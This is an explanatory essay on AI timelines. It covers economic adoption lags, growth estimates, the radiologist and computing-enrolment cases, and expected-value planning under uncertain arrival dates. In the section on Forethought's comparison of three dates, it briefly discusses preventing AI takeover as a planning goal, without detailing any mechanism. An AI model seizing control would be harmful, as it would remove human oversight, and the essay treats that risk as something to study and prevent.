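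Their argument separates four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals learn to use the products, and eventually organisations, laws and professional habits change to suit them. Different things limit the speed of each step. A model that passes the bar exam isn't yet a tool that lawyers can rely on, because legal work differs from answering exam questions. Once a reliable tool exists, lawyers need time to learn it. A firm whose lawyers have learned it may still bill by the hour, which gives it little reason to finish work sooner.

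Changes that need many people to agree are the least predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

They also distinguish having access to AI from using it. One survey found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024. But most used it rarely, so it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason step by step to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

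Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect the economy slowly even if it keeps improving fast, so they were puzzled when GPT-5, a disappointing release, won people over to their view. By the same reasoning, AI's successes in mathematics in 2026 don't refute that view. Evidence about adoption, productivity and employment could, but it takes much longer to collect than benchmark scores. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

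Their position on that point has moved since 2025, when they thought researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI and barely discussed it. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation and put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its agenda. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results.

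They still believe that human and organisational change will set the pace. But they criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. If AI designs drugs faster and clinical trials still take years, Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether the trials could be made faster too. This makes their forecast partly conditional, because a government that took their advice would shorten the delay they predict. (They also call AI "transformative", but in a looser sense than the one used here.)

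### How long electricity took to change factories

Electrification is the standard precedent for a long delay. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light. The 3% figure comes from the economic historian Paul David, whose work Buteau summarises in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

Factories were slow as well. In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly kept this design and used a motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, saved some energy, but machines still had to stand where the belts could reach them.

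The bigger gain came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build on a single floor and stop one machine without stopping the others. But to benefit fully they needed a different building, and few owners wanted to scrap a steam plant that still worked. Unit drive became the norm only in the 1920s. David linked the spread of these motors to a five-percentage-point acceleration in productivity growth between 1919 and 1929, about forty years after the first power stations.

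If AI took a similar course, productivity could grow fastest long after AI had stopped improving. Someone who judged AI by productivity statistics would then see an acceleration while its capabilities were flat. The delay would probably be shorter than forty years, though, because companies can rent AI by the month and don't need new buildings to use it.

### Objections to the normal-technology view

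AI agents could spread much faster than electric motors or personal computers did because they can do some of their own installation. An agent can read a company's manuals, connect its old databases, write the missing software and train the staff. Much of the delay in adopting earlier technologies came from this kind of work, such as redesigning factories around electric motors. New companies could also build themselves around agents from the start and take customers from older firms that were slow to change.

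Programming shows how quickly people can adopt AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical essay, reports that some companies write very little code by hand and that the coding agent Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. But programmers don't need anyone's permission to use a new tool. Agents can't change who is legally responsible for a diagnosis or persuade two departments to merge. They are likely to shorten the delay in adoption a lot where the obstacle is effort or skill, but much less where it is law, liability or a conflict of interest.

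The same essay disputes the evidence on adoption because a survey of adults leaves out companies that build AI into their own systems and probably misses the heaviest individual users. This objection has become stronger since the survey in August 2024, because occasional use can hardly explain how fast the leading AI companies' revenue has grown.

Its most fundamental objection is to the comparison with electricity. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI can replace the thinking. On this argument, slow adoption reflects how institutions work and is no evidence that AI resembles earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually comes to do much of what people do over a few decades.

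This is a good objection to the name and to any forecast that goes far beyond the next few decades, but a much weaker one to the claim about speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035.

Commentators also disagree about what people will do in the meantime. Narayanan predicts that most tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. Chess is a discouraging precedent. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a computer, which he believed could beat any computer alone. According to the critical essay, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess rewards computing speed and most work doesn't. If AI stays near its present level, they will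 probably be right for some time, because people will still be needed wherever AI is unreliable.

### From automated tasks to economic growth

Economists often estimate the effect of non-transformative AI by adding up the costs it saves. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, used a version of this method in 2024. In its simplest form:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × share of those tasks that pay to automate × cost saving on each

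A given percentage saving on a task raises productivity in proportion to the task's share of the economy's costs. Suppose an economy spends $100 on everything it produces, including $30 on tasks AI could help with. For half of that spending, $15, AI is still cheaper after paying for installation and checking. It cuts the cost of those tasks by 30%, saving $4.50. The economy can now make the same goods for $95.50 and spend the rest on something else, so productivity has risen by about 4.5%. If this takes ten years, it adds about 0.44 percentage points to annual growth.

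The answer depends heavily on the inputs. All those in the table are illustrative.

| Tasks affected | Share that pays to automate | Cost saving | Total gain | Added growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 15% | 0.75% | 0.07 points |
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 4.5% | 0.44 points |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 9% | 0.87 points |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 1.8 points |

Only the values in the last row would double TFP growth from its current 1%. If the second row's other values stayed the same, AI would have to affect 70% of all tasks to double it.

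Published estimates cover much of this range. Karger and colleagues report that, by Acemoglu's method, AI adds around 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, the same as the first row. Acemoglu thinks most of the tasks AI can affect have low value, can't yet be automated reliably, or both. Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimate 0.25 to 0.6 points, and Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3.

Estimates of AI's effect on GDP are usually higher than estimates of its effect on TFP, because companies also buy more equipment when productivity rises. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US GDP by 0.93% to 1.56% over ten years, depending on how much investment it attracts. Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption could raise annual world GDP by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. Economists using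 broadly similar reasoning differ by a factor of five or more, mainly because they disagree about how many tasks will be worth automating and how soon.

If AI stops improving, its adoption raises growth only until every company that benefits from AI has adopted it. After that, productivity stays 4.5% higher, but growth returns to its old rate. If adoption takes twenty years instead of ten, the extra growth is 0.22 percentage points a year, which would be hard to detect among the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

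The method has two large omissions. It counts only savings on existing tasks, so it misses products that nobody could make before. It also treats research like any other task, although a cheaper way to make discoveries could raise productivity for decades. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains from AI to be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas. At roughly that point, AI would also become transformative.

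### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for another National Bureau of Economic Research paper. The median economist expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Most official and private forecasts for the 2020s are close to 2%. The economists' median forecasts for TFP growth were 1.2% a year in the late 2020s and 1.5% in the late 2040s. The worked example would raise TFP growth from 1% to 1.44%, close to their forecast for the late 2040s.

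The survey also described three levels of AI capability in 2030. On average, economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even if progress was rapid, the median economist expected GDP growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%, while AI experts expected 5.3%. The economists forecast that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work by 2050, down from 62%, and that AI would account for roughly 10 million of the lost jobs.

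The survey closed before most of the acceleration of 2026, so economists would probably now put the chance of rapid progress above 14%. That might not change their growth forecasts much, since even certainty of rapid progress would raise the median economist's forecast only from 2.5% to 3.5%. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about the effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would exist. Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion as the reason growth would stay modest.

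Whether their forecast for rapid progress counts as transformative AI also depends on the measure. They expected TFP to grow by 2.5% a year in that scenario, well over twice the present rate. That meets the numerical test, but the economy they described would grow about as fast as America's did in the 1990s.

The sample is small. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists who finished it were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers made little difference to the growth forecasts. A more serious concern is that past technologies may not be a good guide to AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Economists who use electricity and computers as precedents are in effect assuming the normal-technology view.

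### More code than finished software

Software is the best place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI sooner than almost anyone else. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Writing code is only one step in producing software. The others include deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and fixing what users complain about. By Amdahl's law, the steps that speed up less limit how much faster the whole process can get. If the two figures described the same projects, they would imply that writing code had been a little over a third of the work of a release.

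The weak growth in downloads also suggests that people have only so much time and need for new software. Neither releases nor downloads capture the value of the large amount of software that companies write for their own use. Even so, using the 180% as the cost saving in the growth formula would greatly overstate what the economy gained.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

Workforce planners face the same gap between tasks and results. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

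Ten years later, the United States has a shortage of radiologists. Their number has grown by about 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), and their caseload rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Hospitals and clinics were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026. Average pay in 2025 was $571,000 by one estimate and $520,000 by another. The lower figure is 48% more than in 2015, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

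Several things kept demand high:

- Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, so they spend time saved on scans on other work.
- Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.
- AI helped make scans cheaper and quicker, so doctors ordered more of them.
- America aged. The population over 65 grew by 38.6% between 2010 and 2020, according to *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage*.

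Experts disagree about whether AI was also worse at the job than it seemed. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's talk, argues in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that AI does well at detecting specific things in clean data, but such cases are a minority. Narayanan doubts that radiologists have kept their jobs because of any particular ability that AI lacks. If Gans is right, better AI could still make Hinton's prediction come true late. But insurance rules and rising demand could protect the job even from excellent AI.

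Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models the job task by task, concludes that AI is unlikely to cause job losses among radiologists within five years, because the number of scans will keep growing. This finding is some reassurance to radiologists but much less to other professions. People tell the radiologists' story because the prediction failed so badly, and few jobs combine legal protection with demand that rises as the work gets cheaper. Narayanan acknowledges in his slides that the internet decimated some professions while it helped workers in the vast majority.

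Hinton's advice could have made the shortage of radiologists worse. American radiologists train for about five or six years after four years of medical school. A student who gave up on radiology in 2016 would have qualified around 2025 or 2026, during the shortage, and nobody could have replaced that student quickly.

### The fall in computing students

Unlike the radiologists who ignored Hinton, students may now be turning away from computing because they expect AI to take the jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures released in October. Over two years, enrolment in these programmes fell by 18% at undergraduate level and 27% at graduate level, although total undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly. Most of the remaining students had started in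 earlier years, so the fall among new entrants was probably larger.

The evidence that AI is causing the loss of entry-level coding jobs is less clear than press reports suggest. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to firms' adoption of AI, so something else may have caused much of it. Karger and colleagues describe both studies.

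Someone who started a four-year computing degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030. If AI can replace an AI company's programmers by mid-2028, which Kokotajlo thought about as likely as not, many of the students who decided against computing degrees will have chosen well. If AI stays near its present level, companies will need people who can direct AI to write large amounts of code and review the results, and fewer graduates will have those skills.

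### The cost of each mistake

If too few people are trained, the shortage is slow to fix. Employers can't hire radiologists who were never trained, so a shortage lasts at least as long as it takes to train new ones. Higher pay attracts some people back and persuades others to retire later, but patients wait longer in the meantime. A shortage also leaves fewer experienced people to teach the next group.

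Training people for work that then disappears wastes their years of study and often leaves them in debt. Part of the loss is recoverable, since a programmer's knowledge is useful in other jobs that involve AI. But if AI can soon do nearly all cognitive work, those jobs may disappear too.

Students who train for work that disappears bear most of the loss themselves, while much of the harm from a shortage of workers falls on patients, customers and employers. Students acting in their own interest may therefore avoid a threatened profession even when society would be better off if more of them entered it. This is a good reason for governments or employers to share the risk by paying for some of the training.

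The length of a training course makes a large difference. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) describes a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, in the San Francisco Bay Area. The University of California, San Francisco, where Jones works, trains its own staff for the job in 18 months for $15,000 each. The median pay for the job in the region is about $142,000.

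Suppose an assistant earning $70,000 takes the course and loses another $35,000 by working fewer hours. The higher salary would cover the combined cost of $50,000 in about eight months, so the course would be worth taking even if AI and robots were certain to replace technologists in five years. On the same assumption, ten years of training to become a radiologist would be a very bad investment.

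Short courses can't prepare people for every job, and Jones worries that AI is absorbing the routine work that beginners used to learn from. A company that stops hiring junior staff saves money at once, but in ten years it will have few experienced senior staff. That won't hurt the company if AI can do the senior work by then, but if AI has stalled, the company will have to compete for the few people who were trained with every other company that made the same decision.

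Retraining can reduce the harm from the opposite mistake. Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied a US programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. According to Karger and colleagues, they found that it shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average, raised cumulative earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself. About 72% of the economists surveyed by Karger's team supported retraining for workers displaced by AI, although they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy. The trade programme worked in an economy with plenty of other jobs, so it is much better evidence of how retraining would work in a world of useful AI than in one where AI can do almost everything.

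## How to plan when the arrival date is unknown

Students choosing a degree, and the governments and employers that will need them, must decide before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive. They could plan for the likeliest date, but a date can be likely and still be one they can do little about. The usual rule for decisions under uncertainty is to work out how much good a plan would do in each scenario, weight each result by the scenario's probability and add them up:

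expected value of a plan = sum of (probability of each scenario × good the plan does in it)

The second factor is leverage, or how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. A safety researcher might give early arrival only a 20% chance, but expect to do five times as much good in that case because few other people would have had time to help. If she has to concentrate on one scenario, the expected good is 0.2 × 5 = 1 from preparing for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from preparing for later arrival. She should therefore prepare for early arrival even though she thinks it unlikely. If she could do only three times as much good, the first figure would fall to 0.6, and she should prepare for later arrival.

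In November 2020, when his own forecasts were moving earlier, Kokotajlo posted *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He asked other forum users whether he should systematically act as if AI would come early, perhaps because safety work would then be more neglected.

### Hedging, betting and planning for the median

Hedging against early arrival means giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Work that takes longer to pay off still continues. Betting on early arrival means dropping any work that pays off only if AI comes late. In his essay for Forethought, Ord urges governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may have moved from hedging to betting, though he admits it is hard to know how they divide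 their effort overall.

A third approach, planning for the median date, can be wrong in every scenario. In an example with illustrative numbers, a government gives a 50% chance to arrival in 2029 and a 50% chance to arrival in 2049. By the usual convention, its median is the midpoint, 2039, a year in which it doesn't expect AI to arrive. It can spend its budget on a one-year emergency plan, a ten-year programme or a twenty-year programme.

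| Plan | Good done if AI arrives in 2029 | Good done if AI arrives in 2049 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Ten-year programme | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Twenty-year programme | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Half the budget on the emergency plan, half on the twenty-year programme | 7 | 14 | 10.5 |

The ten-year programme suits the median arrival date but is a mistake if AI arrives much earlier or later. It won't be ready by 2029, and if AI doesn't arrive until 2049, the government will have had time for something better.

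The last row assumes that half the money buys 70% of the benefit, because the government would fund the most useful work first. If half the money bought only half the benefit, splitting the budget would have an expected value of 7.5, and the government should put everything into the twenty-year programme instead.

The long tails of real timelines cause a milder version of the same problem, even without such a large gap in the middle. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a project timed to finish just before his 2030 median would have a nearly 50% chance of being too late. In many of the cases where it wasn't too late, there would have been time for a much more ambitious project.

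Diminishing returns also mean that people with identical timelines should often do different work. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that staff at leading AI developers and people in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, similarly wants somebody to prepare for each plausible period but doesn't think every individual has to prepare for all of them. If every funder used the same forecast and funded only the top-ranked projects, slow projects would get nothing, even though the first million dollars for a slow project might do more good than the thousandth million for emergency work.

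### When a slow project is worth starting

One project yields 10 units of good immediately. Another yields 15, but only if AGI does not arrive within five years. If p is the chance that AGI arrives in that time, the second project has an expected value of 15 × (1 − p), which is more than 10 when p is below one in three.

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%. At that probability, the slow project is worth 12 units, so he should choose it. He made the estimate in March 2026 and hadn't changed his median by July, so the estimate doesn't account for METR's November findings about Anthropic. Even if he raised his estimate to 30%, the slow project would still be the better choice.

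Someone who sees a one-in-two chance that AI will make the slow project useless should choose differently, because the project is then worth only 7.5. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, is close to this position. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he said he expected full automation of AI research and development around 2030 or 2031. His median for AI that beats all humans on the job was around 2033. The right choice for him therefore depends on which of these two developments would make the slow project useless.

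In general, a slow project has to be at least 1/(1 − p) times as good as the quick alternative, where p is the probability that AGI will come first. That is 1.25 times for Ord, whose p is 20%, twice for someone at 50%, and ten times for someone at 90%. Ord said in the interview that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to early arrival, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

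He gives examples of slow projects with large effects. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He also saw AI governance grow from an idea that one colleague struggled to explain to him into a field with hundreds of practitioners. Both succeeded, though, and most new organisations and fields achieve far less, so the 15 units in the example have to be an average that includes the failures.

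Ord applies the same reasoning to books. When he was deciding whether to write *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's survival, he worried that AGI might arrive too soon. There turned out to be time, and many people who work on those risks have told him that the book inspired them. Afterwards he believed it was too late to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an impact, including time for planning, finding a publisher, writing, publication and readers' responses. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. For someone who puts the chance at one in two, it keeps only half, so it would have to be twice as good as the best quick alternative to be worth writing.

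Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. One reason a quicker option may be better is that AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, which makes quick work more valuable. If this raised the quick project's value from 10 units to 13, the quick project would beat the slow one even on Ord's timeline.

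The slow project becomes more attractive, however, if it is useful even when unfinished. If it still yields 3 units when AGI interrupts it, it is the better choice up to a 42% chance of AGI within five years, instead of 33%. Half a book is of little use, but a doctoral student in AI safety could help in an emergency before finishing the degree.

People may also avoid slow projects because they imagine feeling foolish if AI made years of work pointless. Ord replies that someone can feel like a "chump" without having made the wrong decision. On his timeline, one in five people who correctly choose a five-year project will see AI arrive before they finish.

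### Forethought's comparison of three dates

The examples so far have simply assumed how much good a project does. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, tries to estimate how leverage varies with the date. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

- **The end of 2027.** A leading American company probably gets there first, in a world much like today's, and AI then improves very quickly.
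- **The end of 2035.** AI at today's level or better has had a decade to spread. There may have been a brief AI winter, and other companies may have overtaken the current leaders.
- **The end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI probably improves more slowly after it automates research.

MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to prevent AI from taking over, and the other is to make the future better if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. If S is the chance of avoiding a takeover and V is the value of the future without one, the expected value of the future is S × V (counting a future after a takeover as worth nothing). The benefit of each kind of work is then:

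benefit of preventing takeover = increase in S × V

benefit of improving the future = S × increase in V

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator would have ruined the future anyway, and there is less to gain from better institutions if AI is likely to destroy them.

To estimate V, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. Each probability assumes that AI hasn't taken over and that things have gone well in the rows above. In each cell, Taylor's guess comes first and MacAskill's second.

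| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding serious failures to improve those values or strike bargains over them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
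| **Product** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.16 / 0.042** |

Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30–50% more if the arrival date is 2035 than if it is 2027, and 55–90% more than if it is 2045. The upper end of the second range seems too high, because Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but the note lists 0.14. Using the products in the table narrows that range to about 60–75%.

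The estimates rest almost entirely on judgement. Taylor's values are about four or five times as high as MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to end up with power. That disagreement doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends only on ratios. But Taylor and MacAskill call several of their numbers "illegible guesses", and they concede that 2027 could easily have come out as the best date if they had made the estimates on a different day. They had expected later dates to look better. They reasonably consider the method more important than the numbers.

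The assumption about China changed their minds most. Taylor puts China's chance of gaining a decisive lead over all other countries at 10% for the earliest arrival date, 30% for the middle one and 50% for the last. If China gains that lead, Taylor gives about a 50% chance that a tiny group ends up in control. If the United States gains it, that chance is 22%, 10% and 7% for the same three dates. On these estimates, a later arrival makes Chinese dominance more likely and an American coup less likely.

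If China's chance stayed at 10% on every date, with no other country gaining the lead instead, Taylor's value for 2045 would rise to about 0.20, almost the same as the value for 2027. The value for 2035 would rise to 0.31 and still be the highest, partly because worries about China also lowered the guesses in other rows. But the comparison requires forecasting both countries' industry and politics nearly 20 years ahead, which may be harder than forecasting AI. Ord thinks it is very hard to predict even what condition America will be in by the late 2030s.

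The advice depends on the kind of work and who is doing it. For preventing takeover, Forethought recommends that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start at once focus on early dates, when people like them will be scarce. It recommends that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively before the end of 2027, whereas a longer wait would leave time to train people and start organisations. If AI improves more slowly in that scenario, funders might also be able to use large numbers of AI systems as researchers while keeping them under human control.

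For people who want to improve the future if AI doesn't take over, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on 2045. It expects the chance of avoiding a takeover to be higher by then, and it can't tell whether these people could achieve more or less than at earlier dates.

This advice covers only leverage, so anyone who follows it still has to multiply by the probability of each date. If a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by two percentage points if the date is 2027, but by only one if it is 2035, then by Taylor's numbers the researcher has about 1.5 times as much leverage on the earlier date. But if the researcher also thinks 2035 is twice as likely, preparing for 2035 is the better choice.

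Funders also have to decide how fast to spend, and models of that decision give very different answers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* finds that a funder should spend about 12% of its money a year over a decade in an intermediate scenario, and more if AGI is due around 2030 and safety is hard. In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even on an aggressive timeline. Ignoring investment returns, a funder would have 28% of its money left after ten years of spending at 12%, and about 60% at 5%. The second analysis describes its own model as incorrect, and its many assumptions help explain why the two results differ so much.

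### Whether to wait for better evidence

A planner who is unsure can also postpone the decision. Waiting is most valuable when a choice is hard to reverse and better evidence is coming. As an illustration, suppose emergency preparations cost 100 units and prevent 300 units of harm if AI arrives early, but achieve nothing if it doesn't, and the chance of early arrival is 40%.

| Approach | Calculation | Expected value |
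|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0.4 × 300 − 100 | 20 |
| Wait, with a timely warning guaranteed | 0.4 × (300 − 100) | 80 |
| Wait, with a one-in-ten chance of a timely warning | 0.1 × 80 | 8 |
| Spend 10 on a pilot that raises the chance of a timely response to one in two | 0.5 × 80 − 10 | 30 |

If a timely warning is guaranteed, waiting is much better than starting now, because the planner makes the preparations only if they are needed. But if the chance of a timely warning is one in four or less, waiting is no better than starting now.

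Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI is very unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be possible. He also warns that ministers may treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Evidence that arrives in the meantime tends to move forecasts without settling them. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt reports that his chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to just under 30%. That is a large change, but someone who had waited for it would still not know whether to expect full automation by then.

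The pilot in the table would make waiting less dangerous. A government could draft emergency rules and train a small team now, so that it needs less warning to finish preparing.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, models a similar choice for companies. A company can install AI now, run a pilot or wait. After a pilot or a wait, it sees how much AI has improved and installs it only if that would be profitable. Uncertainty makes piloting and waiting more valuable, because the company gains if AI is unexpectedly good and doesn't have to install AI that disappoints. Uncertainty doesn't change the expected value of installing now, which depends only on the average improvement. A pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

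In the model, faster progress can make companies less eager to install AI today. Ignoring what a company learns from using AI, faster progress favours waiting if the company's chance of wanting AI later is higher than the share of future improvements that a system installed now could use. If that chance is 80% and today's system could use only 30% of future improvements, faster progress should make the company more inclined to wait. If the company could easily replace the system's underlying AI model and so use 90% of the improvements, faster progress would favour installing now.

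The model is less useful for a government preparing for transformative AI, because the company in it always sees the result before it has to choose. This leaves out the danger that worries Ord. A government that waits too long to prepare for an AI takeover may not get another chance, unlike a hospital that puts off buying an AI system and can still buy one the following year.

### Triggers that commit a planner to act

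A trigger is a measured sign that sets off an action the planner chose in advance. In the interview, Ord illustrates this with the volcano again. The town can't build lava barriers within a year, so it needs an evacuation plan that starts at the first signs of an eruption. But it should also begin work on the barriers, in case the eruption is ten years away.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, proposes two signs that should make planners reconsider their longer timelines. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the other is the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. The report also recommends that safety measures respond to what AI can do, while changes to workforce policy can follow observed effects on jobs and productivity. However, seeing either sign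 would not commit anyone to a particular action.

The first sign may already have appeared, depending on which kind of project counts. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at fairly difficult software tasks that take a person years, provided the results were cheap and easy to check. But in Epoch's November test, AI didn't meet the standard Epoch sets for its own employees on any of the tasks. A government that hadn't specified which projects count would be arguing about definitions when it had planned to act.

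It is hard to find a sign that is both meaningful and easy to measure. The AI Futures Project now gives less weight to time horizons, because nobody knows what task length corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any does. It prefers the coding speed-up, but much of that evidence comes from surveys of AI companies' staff. RAND warns that companies may be reluctant to share such figures if they fear regulation, so an outside body should check any figure that would trigger new rules.

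A trigger also has to leave enough time for the action. The table shows how long it would take to get from various coding speed-ups to the Automated Coder under Kokotajlo's August estimates, and how long it would take if doublings took an illustrative 10 months instead of 5.

| Speed-up that sets off the trigger | Warning if doublings take 5 months | Warning if doublings take 10 months |
|---|---|---|
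| 2x | 21 months | 42 months |
| 5x | 11 months | 22 months |
| 10x | 5 months | 11 months |

If legislators waited for a 5x speed-up before starting on a law that takes two years to pass, the law would come too late even with the slower doubling time. With the faster one, it would come too late even if they started at the 2x speed-up that Kokotajlo estimated for August 2026. They would have to start without waiting for a further sign, or do enough of the work in advance that the rest takes only a few months.

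An earlier trigger gives more warning but also more false alarms. Cheap, reversible actions can therefore have low thresholds, while expensive ones need stronger evidence. The emergency preparations described above cost 100 and prevent 300 of harm, so they are worth starting only if the chance of early arrival is above one in three. A lack of progress can also be a trigger. For example, if AI made almost no progress through two generations of chips, a government could move some of its emergency budget into slower projects.

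### Measures that work whatever the date

Some measures may be worth taking whenever AI arrives, which would spare planners much of this calculation. RAND's report lists several, including technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. Another RAND report, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes a whole strategy meant to work regardless of the course AGI takes. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, develop defences against rivals' military AI, and keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win a race or slow it down.

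The table tests several measures, including some that Ord and Forethought discuss. To pass, a measure must do a worthwhile amount of good both if transformative AI arrives within five years and if it takes twenty or more.

| Measure | Early arrival | Late arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff who can test AI systems | Useful soon after they are hired | Useful if their training keeps up | Passes |
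| A written emergency plan | Useful at once | Cheap to keep up to date | Passes |
| Contracts that let an agency switch AI models | Make upgrades quick | Prevent dependence on one supplier | Passes |
| Detailed safety plans based on today's techniques | Very useful | Probably obsolete | Fails |
| Outreach to high-school students | Too late to help much | Could produce many researchers | Fails |
| Support for candidates for junior political office | Too late to help much | Some may reach senior office | Fails |
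| A European alternative to American AI | Too late | Could matter enormously | Fails |

Most of the measures that pass build general skills or keep options open. Those that fail need either many years or a world that changes little. Ord recommends being less enthusiastic about anything tailored to today's world, because by 2035 the leading companies and core technologies could be different and unemployment could be in double digits. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy probably passes in part. Resilience is useful whenever transformative AI arrives, but defences against rivals' military AI may not be ready if it arrives early, and those designed for today's threats could be outdated in twenty years.

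A measure can pass the test without being the best use of money. In the example of the government with two possible dates, a measure that did 6 units of good on either date would pass easily. But the split budget did more good on both, with 7 units on one date and 14 on the other.

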